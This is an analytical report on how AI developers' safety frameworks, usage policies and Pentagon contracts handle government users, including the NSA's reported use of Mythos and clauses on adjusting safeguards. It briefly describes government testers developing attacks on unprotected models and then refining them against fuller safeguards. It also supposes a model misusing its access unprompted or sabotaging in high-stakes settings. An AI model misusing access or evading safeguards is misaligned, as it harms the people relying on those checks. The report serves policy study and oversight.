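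The conflict is clearest in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which concerns fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as weapons development. A defence ministry may want such progress if it shifts the balance in its country's favour. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to measure, so its testing under this threshold could miss a model that was unusually good at missile design.

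CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Officials who see AI this way will want the strongest models for themselves as well as protection from everyone else's.

### Threat actor, customer and tester

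One of the three roles a state can have in a safety framework is that of a threat actor, which misuses a model or steals its weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required security against "state-level adversaries" for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic has also seen misuse of this sort. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations among the operations the company disrupted.

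A state can be a trusted customer, like Claude Gov's users, or a testing partner that looks for weaknesses, and in both roles it gets abilities that the developer withholds from others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so the testers could develop attacks on an unprotected model and then refine them against stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. An attacker would value all of this, so a tester can receive more sensitive access than most customers.

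These roles depend on what a government is doing with the model, and they can overlap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the British counterparts of the National Security Agency (NSA) have said they can use Anthropic's Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute. This may be innocent, since an institute that tests models' hacking skills needs people who understand hacking. But a developer that gives testers a model without safeguards also needs to know who else in that government has access to it.

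The US government is taking on more of the testing role. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would share new models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. In August, officials told leading developers that the government would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, break into classified American systems, or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons. The two cyber criteria concern attacks on the United States, so a model would not fail them for being able to break into Chinese classified systems, although it could probably break into American ones too.

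### Whom the thresholds describe

The upper weapons threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy concerned help for "moderately resourced state programs", such as designing novel weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. The threshold made no exception for allies, so a mid-sized friendly state with a weapons programme could have fitted the description. A model that could give such a state this much help would have reached the threshold whoever bought it, even if the buyer was the United States, which has far more than moderate resources. Anthropic expected such a model to need its ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had not yet written. The policy therefore treated states as a danger but did not settle what to do when a state was also a customer.

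The current version replaces the state programme with "a well-resourced team". Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if it lets such a team develop and deploy a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A national laboratory easily has those resources. But Anthropic adds that it means teams "realistic for real-world threat actors", so it could exclude a friendly agency.

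Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation on automated research covers all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", which includes the NSA and its Chinese counterpart. However, the recommendation is about catastrophic harm, and Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most of these agencies' work does not fit that description. Stealing a foreign ministry's documents falls well short of it, but disabling a rival's nuclear command system might not.

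OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe different users for different dangers:

| Threshold | User or threat described | Could a customer state fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, upper weapons threshold | State programmes with moderate resources | Yes, if it is not too well resourced |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | By its resources, yes, but Anthropic may not regard it as a threat actor |
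| Anthropic 3.4, automated research (recommendation) | Any user, including those backed by top-tier states | Yes |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Novices, with terrorism by non-state actors as the threat | No |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | "Unilateral actors" hacking military or industrial systems | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Possibly a small state |
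| Google DeepMind, cyber | No limit on the kind of user | Yes |

A common reply is that these models give advanced states little they don't already have. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is what a team could do with only the best models of 2023. If a state can already do much more than that, removing the safeguards for that state adds little danger.

One objection to this reply is that an agency that gains little from a model has little reason to fight for it. But demand alone doesn't prove that the gain is dangerous, since the agency may only want cheaper or quicker staff work. The reply therefore needs testing in each field.

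### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic first gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, announced that the company would not make the model generally available, largely because of these skills. Selected partners could use it, but only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. The NSA's obstacles were therefore Anthropic's choice of partners and the terms it set for them, and the company could change both without amending its framework.

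On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks between the White House and Anthropic about using Mythos across the federal government. Three days later, Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was already using the model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was trying to cut Anthropic off. About 40 organisations had access, of which Anthropic had named 12. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but other organisations mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

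Reports of offensive cyber work followed in June. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the Financial Times, describes the engineers as adapting the model and supporting its use. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, describes them as showing officials how to use it and building custom applications. The difference matters because a retrained Mythos would raise the same testing problem as Case B, while software built around the model would not. It was also unclear whether anyone was using the model in live operations.

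The fullest account is the August New York Times article, which drew on current and former officials. They said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, and was using them to test the military's own defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Tests were also under way to see whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official said shutting down this use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

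A search for weaknesses in Chinese networks is hard to reconcile with terms that allow only defensive use. Anthropic may have agreed on different terms with the NSA, or it may interpret "defensive" broadly. The anonymous officials may also have some details wrong. Anthropic declined to comment on the first Axios report. The NSA's reported use is still the closest known match to Case C, in which an intelligence agency gets a dangerous, unreleased model with its safeguards off, although it remains unconfirmed which safeguards the NSA's version had.

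The NSA did lose some access for a time, but its own government was responsible. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the loss of the newer model in late June. That month the administration had barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's model, and it lifted the bar two weeks later without a public explanation. *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs. That use is well within Anthropic's original terms.

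The claim that advanced states gain little is weak in cybersecurity. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The NSA's chief reportedly said that it had cracked almost all of the systems within hours. That remark is second-hand, and authorised testers may start with access that a foreign attacker would not have. But the owners of these systems have more money and expertise than almost any other defender, so a model that quickly finds flaws they have missed gives them something new. The same skill should be useful against well-defended foreign networks, even if the results there are less dramatic.

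Skilled operators have also found uses for AI that suit their existing methods. The security publication Lawfare discusses SilkParasite, an espionage group that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. The group uses AI to develop, test and debug its own hacking tools while trying to stay hidden. An earlier operation, which seemed to be exploring how AI could support China's Ministry of State Security, let Claude do the hacking itself and was noisier and more error-prone.

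The reply is right that weaker attackers may gain more in relative terms, and Otto writes that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had. But a state can lose part of its lead and still become more dangerous than it was. Losing that lead also gives its agencies another reason to ask for models the public can't use.

### Nuclear weapons and the national laboratories

In the nuclear field, the state tests AI models as well as buying them. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, to find out whether Claude could contribute to nuclear proliferation. In August 2025, the company announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the department's laboratories. In preliminary tests, the classifier distinguished worrying nuclear conversations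 from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Developers need this kind of help because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so their own staff may not know which answers are dangerous or be allowed to find out.

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). The stated purposes included reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI did not announce that it had removed any nuclear safeguard for the laboratories, so it isn't publicly known whether refusals or filters hindered the scientists' work.

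The frameworks themselves would impose few obstacles to nuclear weapons work at a US laboratory. Of the three main developers, only Google DeepMind still has a nuclear threshold, and it does not cover such a laboratory. If the laboratory used Claude for warhead physics, the most relevant part of Anthropic's policy would be the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic does not yet include weapons work in its tests for that threshold.

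The claim that advanced states gain little is strongest for nuclear weapons. The United States has designed them for more than 80 years and has test data that no AI company can match. For a state without nuclear weapons, one of the main barriers is getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model's advice can lower that barrier but not remove it. A state with a smaller programme could still gain from engineering help, and Anthropic had such states in mind in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even established weapons laboratories might gain a lot from a model that did years of research in months, though it would speed up their work rather than give them forbidden knowledge.

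A more immediate danger is that AI could hack the computers around nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that US agencies have spent money on testing whether hostile AI systems could crack nuclear codes. The government's new reviews also cover the networks that control the weapons. A model with no knowledge of physics could be a nuclear risk if it were good enough at hacking, and a framework with a nuclear threshold but no cyber threshold would miss this.

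### Biodefence

Biodefence laboratories study dangerous pathogens to detect them and to develop vaccines and treatments, so the biology filters on public models block some of their requests. OpenAI gave some of these laboratories trusted access to GPT-Rosalind in June 2026. It described the programme in July without naming these partners or reporting what they had done with the model. Outsiders also do not know which requests the model now answers for them.

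The claim that advanced states gain little is plausible for known pathogens, where a model mostly saves a state's own virologists time, but much weaker for novel weapons. A model above Anthropic's threshold gives a state a capability it lacks unless the state already employs enough of the few hundred leading specialists. Many governments with respectable laboratories would not have enough of them, and some parts of the US government might not either.

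A state's aims are also harder to judge in biology than in the nuclear and cyber fields, where a government can openly admit to having weapons or a hacking force. Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but allows research for protective purposes, so any government that asks a developer for help will describe the work as defence. This will usually be true, but a developer that sees only a series of questions about how a virus spreads would struggle to identify the exceptions.

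The case for supplying biodefence agencies therefore depends partly on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI names biological security as a field where it can give defenders a meaningful advantage. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was more pessimistic about models that help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Both views can be right if access is narrow, because a laboratory can use a powerful model to work on defences while amateurs have no access to it. But defences such as vaccines take time to test and manufacture, so the laboratory would need the model well before attackers had anything similar.

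## Usage policies and their exceptions for government agencies

A developer's usage policy is the main document governing whether a spy agency may use a model to break into a foreign network or an army may use it to pick targets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) deals with catastrophic risks and explicitly leaves "other concerns" to the Usage Policy and the company's research on AI's effects on society. This division matters for government customers because Anthropic wrote an exception for them into the Usage Policy but not the RSP.

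### How the two kinds of rule differ

The table compares the RSP with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026.

| | Usage Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a rule | What someone does with any Claude model | Mainly what a model is able to do |
| Harm addressed | Many kinds, from spam and fraud to surveillance and weapons | Catastrophes, such as existential threats |
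| Who may grant exceptions | Anthropic, by contract with "certain governmental customers" | No government exception, but trusted users may be exempt from classifiers |
| How it can change | Anthropic updates it, with no set procedure | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What Anthropic must disclose | Nothing about its exceptions | Risk Reports, including the existence of each redaction |

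Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids using Claude to develop biological or chemical weapons, and its RSP commits the company to safeguards that make this hard to do. An agency may therefore need both a contract that allows a use the Usage Policy normally bans and an adjustment to Anthropic's classifiers, which will otherwise still block the request. Admission to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, or to its counterpart for the life sciences, does not by itself permit a banned use.

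The RSP has changed more often than the Usage Policy, even though changes to the RSP require board approval. Anthropic has updated it four times since February 2026, and only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the Usage Policy since September 2023. Anthropic published the latest one five weeks before it took effect, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The more important difference is that Anthropic can change the usage rules for a single agency by contract without changing the public text.

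The Usage Policy places most disclosure duties on customers. For example, a benefits office that uses Claude to recommend who qualifies for help must tell applicants that AI was involved and have a qualified person review the recommendation. Anthropic has no matching duty to name the agencies with special terms or to describe those terms.

Until November, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. Now, as Rijo points out, it can act if it suspects one. The stricter rule makes little difference where the company cannot see what users are doing. Anthropic did not monitor the use of Claude Gov when it last described the arrangement, so it would probably have to hear of a violation from the agency or a whistleblower.

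### Anthropic's exceptions since 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June of that year, already contained today's clause on government customers, word for word. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harm. The clause doesn't specify who at Anthropic makes this judgement, and it doesn't exclude any of the policy's prohibitions from such tailoring.

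Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the company's first exceptions to its usage policy, made when two Claude 3 models became available through Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it, for example to uncover sabotage or secret influence campaigns, to fight human trafficking, or to warn of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Agencies needed an exception for this work because the general policy banned tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which intelligence analysts do routinely.

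Every other restriction stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Another Anthropic statement of the exceptions also lists domestic surveillance among the uses still forbidden.

Anthropic also tied the exceptions to its safety framework by limiting them to models at ASL-2, the RSP level below the one that requires special protection against biological weapons. An agency using an ASL-3 model would have to follow the general rules. If agencies use the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov for intelligence analysis, the limit cannot have lasted in that form, because Anthropic places that model under ASL-3. The current Usage Policy has no capability limit on government exceptions, though Anthropic may have put some other condition in its contracts.

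The exceptions had also become much broader by February 2026. In 2024 the selected agencies had received one extra category of permitted use, and everything else on the list stayed banned. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei's account of existing work supports the same conclusion, since it includes operational planning and cyber operations, which are not obviously intelligence analysis. He also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and offered to work with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous ones more reliable. That offer is hard to reconcile with a ban on helping to design weapons. Anthropic must have widened its exceptions at some point, or at least been willing to, yet the wording of the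 public clause that authorises them did not change.

The general rules have become more detailed. Anthropic's current policy bars users from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and from putting weapons on drones. Its surveillance ban extends to battlefield management and the analysis of data already collected. An agency without special terms is therefore explicitly barred from using Anthropic's models for much ordinary military work.

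Anthropic has loosened its rules for police in some respects. In 2024 it banned every official law enforcement application except back-office work and some analysis, such as searches for missing persons. It now bans making or suggesting criminal justice decisions and monitoring people in investigations, but allows law enforcement agencies to do legal research and analysis. This was still stricter than the wording of OpenAI's usage policy, which restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so might have allowed monitoring authorised by law. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed this comparison.

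### The two restrictions in the 2026 dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, two uses that Anthropic's usage terms restricted. In its court complaint, quoted by Lawfare, the company said its Usage Policy "has always conveyed" that Claude should not be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

"Always conveyed" is generous, because the 2024 policy did not mention autonomous weapons or Americans. Its bans on helping to produce or design any weapon and on tracking anyone without consent were broad enough to include both uses. The two restrictions look more like what was left of those bans after Anthropic agreed, or offered, to lift the rest for the military.

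Amodei objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, even where the law has not caught up with it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models are not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not appeal to the RSP when he defended these restrictions, and none of its capability thresholds concerns either use.

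The closest RSP threshold is the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which a model that controlled weapons might one day reach. But it concerns models that could carry out sabotage and so make a global catastrophe much more likely. A weapon mistaking a bus for a tank would be a different kind of harm. The RSP would not clearly have stopped Anthropic from dropping both restrictions. If the Pentagon had accepted them, that would not have settled whether the models it used needed biological safeguards or new tests.

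### OpenAI's national-security principles

OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* on 8 July 2026, after a process that David Kris, an outside national-security expert, helped to run. OpenAI applies them to present and future work, including its existing agreement with the Department of War. According to OpenAI, it will not support four kinds of use:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** This includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and inferring sensitive traits in order to disadvantage someone.
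- **High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement.** A system may not automatically determine, for instance, that a person meets the legal standard for arrest.
- **Force without appropriate human judgement.** OpenAI rules out systems that select and engage targets without suitable human authorisation and limits set by people.
- **Evading the law or oversight.** Examples are war crimes and attempts to get round elections or audits.

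These limits still permit many military and intelligence uses. OpenAI does not exclude offensive military operations or intelligence work, and it rejects the distinction between offence and defence as a basis for its limits. The first prohibition does not cover surveillance of people abroad, and it might not cover a domestic programme with legal authority and some constraints. A person need not approve each action of a weapon, provided people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI allows targeting systems, but they need "heightened scrutiny".

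In its announcement, OpenAI also listed a contractual ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. That sounds stricter than the principles, which could allow some autonomous engagement. OpenAI considers the two consistent, and they are if the principles set a minimum that a contract can exceed.

OpenAI will apply the principles case by case and expects its decisions to build up a body of "case law". The comparison with courts is not very reassuring, since courts normally publish their judgments and allow appeals. OpenAI promises to share its precedents with its own staff, as far as legal and security obligations allow. It will communicate changes to the principles "directly", but it doesn't specify to whom, and it doesn't name the people who decide cases. The practical meaning of the principles could therefore shift over the years without outsiders seeing any change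 in the text.

OpenAI also accepts that in highly sensitive environments its "visibility may appropriately be limited", and says government officials should do the overseeing. It says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor" can meaningfully oversee their use. This condition could lead OpenAI to refuse a contract, but the company decides who counts as an appropriate actor, and the overseer may belong to the same government as the user. OpenAI adds that audit logs, misuse classifiers or AI oversight tools may be needed where the risk is high enough.

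Neither the principles nor the announcement mentions the Preparedness Framework, the High and Critical capability levels, or the Safety Advisory Group. The published process therefore has no step at which reviewers of a government's proposed use must check whether the model has the safeguards its capabilities require, although the omission does not exempt national-security work from the framework.

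OpenAI could cite its national-security principles in a Safeguards Report as grounds for trusting an intelligence agency, but the principles would be weak evidence in a deployment where OpenAI could not see whether the agency followed them.

### Google's withdrawn pledge

Google's AI Principles, which date from 2018, restrict what Google itself will build and sell, so they are not a usage policy in the same sense. They originally listed applications that the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the list covered weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

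Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google deleted those pledges on 4 February 2025. Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms that align with, among other things, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). An employee could have used the old list to show that a weapons contract was off limits, but the new wording requires an argument about what international law permits, which includes many weapons.

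Google did not draw attention to the change. Senator Markey's office complained in its *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* that the closest the accompanying blog post came to mentioning it was a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

Google released an updated safety framework alongside its new principles, according to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*. The framework required approval only before general availability. Until Google widened it in September, a dangerous model built for one military customer could have been subject to neither the approval rule nor the old ban on weapons work, which Google had lifted. There is no evidence that Google supplied such a model in those months.

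### Two examples with opposite results

Suppose an intelligence agency plans to use an unreleased OpenAI model only to translate foreign newspapers. The model is rated High in cybersecurity, and its hacking safeguards are off. This use is consistent with the national-security principles because translation harms nobody's rights and a person reads the result before anyone acts on it.

The Preparedness Framework still applies, because the model can do far more than translate. An employee could give it a different task, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could misuse its access without being told to. OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards against these risks before deployment. The agency's plans to make only limited use of the model would help OpenAI's case, but they would not be enough unless something bound the agency to them.

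Suppose a domestic security agency uses an old, small Claude model to compile a file on every resident of a city by matching purchased records of their movements and web browsing. Amodei has pointed out that the US government can buy such records without a warrant. The ability to match records is nowhere near any threshold in the RSP, so the framework gives Anthropic no reason to object.

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans tracking people without their consent, including through data collected earlier, so an agency would need a special contract for a project that does this. If Anthropic agreed to permit every lawful use, it would give up its main written objection to such a project.

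In Case A, where an agency buys a standard Claude model through a government cloud, the Usage Policy clearly applies because it covers customers who buy through cloud providers and resellers. The agency must follow the ordinary bans unless its contract changes them. The same is true in Case B, where the agency uses a retrained model on a classified network, although special terms are much more likely there and violations are harder to detect.

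The rules that apply in Case C, in which an intelligence agency wants an unreleased model without its cyber or biology safeguards, depend on the capability. Both documents cover biology. The Usage Policy forbids developing a weapon, and the RSP commits Anthropic to protections whatever the agency intends. The RSP has no threshold for hacking, but the Usage Policy forbids anyone to find or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, which a foreign ministry would not give the National Security Agency. The usage terms are therefore Anthropic's main written barrier to offensive hacking by a government customer, and the company can remove that barrier in a contract it has no duty to publish.

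## What the Pentagon contracts say about safeguards

A contract could settle whether a developer keeps its safeguards on a military deployment, but very little of the Pentagon's contracts is public. OpenAI has published some clauses of its agreement and claims it keeps control of its safeguards. Google has reportedly agreed to help change its filters when the government asks. No published clause is known to mention a developer's safety framework.

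### The awards of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025 (CDAO 2025). Each was worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for a variety of missions. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a potential value of just under $2 million for OpenAI's award, with an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

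DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's award was a prototype "other transaction agreement". Congress exempts these agreements from most ordinary procurement rules, so the Pentagon and the developer have more freedom to negotiate terms. A developer could have used that freedom to ask for a clause on its safety framework.

The announcement contained no safety terms. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, the office did not fully answer.

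A year later, Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. This exchange could help a developer learn how its model performs in military use, but it is not a right to monitor users.

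### The direction to seek "any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI.

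An any-lawful-use clause stops a supplier from objecting that its terms forbid a lawful operation, but it does not by itself oblige the supplier to deliver a model that will carry out every lawful request. A supplier could accept the clause and still run a classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents. Hegseth's memo targets usage policies and "ideological 'tuning'", and does not mention capability thresholds, classifiers or safety frameworks.

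The memo also puts pressure on the frameworks by favoring speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A developer that needed longer to test a custom version, or to make its safeguards work on a classified network, would be at a disadvantage. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", whereas most frameworks are based on the view that a developer should sometimes wait.

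According to Amodei, the Pentagon demanded not only the clause but also that Anthropic remove its safeguards against two uses. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labeled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court and lost in September (Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### OpenAI's published clauses

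OpenAI finalised its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and released extracts the next day in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text then sets four limits:

- **Weapons.** The system will not direct autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
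- **High-stakes decisions.** It will not take over other decisions for which the same authorities require a person's approval.
- **Surveillance.** Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and with a list of statutes, orders and directives. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
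- **Policing.** Domestic law enforcement is off limits except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws allow it.

As first published, the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract mostly repeat what the law and the Pentagon's own rules already require. OpenAI's summary is much firmer. It lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as a red line, while the contract bars that use only where some rule requires human control.

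That condition matters because the rules are loose. The Office of Senator Warren pointed out in July that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The main internal rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. If the department decided that a weapon needed no human control, the published clause would not prevent OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI answers that the contract covers only cloud deployment, while a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. That engineering barrier may well work, but it is separate from the wording of the clause.

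OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. They cite the 25 January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 for the duty to test autonomous systems before deployment, but their wording on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without a date. This difference could soon matter, because in June President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. An unpublished clause may also tie the contract to the current versions of the other rules.

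The surveillance terms improved after criticism. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original clause mentioned only "private information", which left out personal data bought from brokers. On 2 March, OpenAI announced added language that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. This is stricter than current law, which allows the government to buy many such records without a warrant.

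The addition still has gaps. It covers only intentional surveillance. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which Americans are not the target. A government lawyer might also argue that the addition's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", mean it forbids nothing the law allows, but that argument would be weak because the second sentence expressly bans monitoring with purchased data.

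OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. The February deal therefore did not cover Case C, in which an intelligence agency gets an unreleased model with its safeguards off, if that agency was the NSA. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's May agreement kept this restriction. Warren asked whether the May terms matched those of 28 February.

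### Who controls OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has described, but not quoted, the contract term that would be most useful for its Preparedness Framework. The company says it retains "full discretion over our safety stack", the set of protections it runs around the model. It promises not to supply models with the guardrails off or without safety training, and says it can run and update classifiers. It also says employees with security clearances will help the government and stay "in the loop". If the contract guarantees all of this, OpenAI can keep whatever safeguards its framework requires for a model at the High threshold, even if a commander would prefer to do without them.

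The contract language that OpenAI quoted contains no such guarantee. The closest phrase is "safety and oversight protocols", and the clause does not specify whose protocols. They might include the Preparedness Framework or only the Pentagon's own procedures. The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released "only snippets" of the deal and that outsiders could not verify its claims.

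The papers released in September settle little. Biddle reports that an amended contract document dated 27 February includes a section headed "System Oversight" whose text is entirely redacted. The section could give OpenAI control of its safeguards or describe how the Pentagon oversees the system. The same document provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands. This supports the company's claim about staff but doesn't show what authority those engineers have.

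By contrast, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this version was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the language and the Pentagon removed it before signing.

OpenAI's account fits its public refusal to supply models without safety training, but the records leave some doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none that it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number.

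Even as a draft, the clause is evidence that the Pentagon wanted something like Case B, a model retrained to refuse less. The Preparedness Framework would not have forbidden OpenAI to agree, but OpenAI would have had to show that monitoring, trust in the customer or some other safeguard made up for the missing refusals. A contractual target for refusals would have left it with fewer ways to show this.

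### Google's reported duty to adjust its filters

Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks on 27 April 2026. The terms let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Google has not published any of the text, but 9to5Google quotes one provision that requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks, and another under which Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

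The evidence for the filter clause is fairly good but narrow. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) had its own source for the "all lawful use" standard, but credited the filter clause to the technology publication The Information. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* also credited the clause to The Information. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so he may have learned the terms inside the company, but he could also have relied on press reports. Google neither confirmed nor denied the clause in the statement 9to5Google printed. The clause is probably real, but its exact wording and any conditions are unverified.

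The contract reportedly also includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Tom's Hardware paraphrases it as saying that the system "shouldn't" be used in these ways. In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, whereas "should not" may only state an expectation. The contract's exact wording may differ from the paraphrase, but Turner's complaint suggests that it uses the weaker form.

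Agreeing to adjust filters does not in itself breach Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework does not require particular filters, and some adjustments would not undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. For example, Google might correct a filter that kept blocking ordinary reports about explosives.

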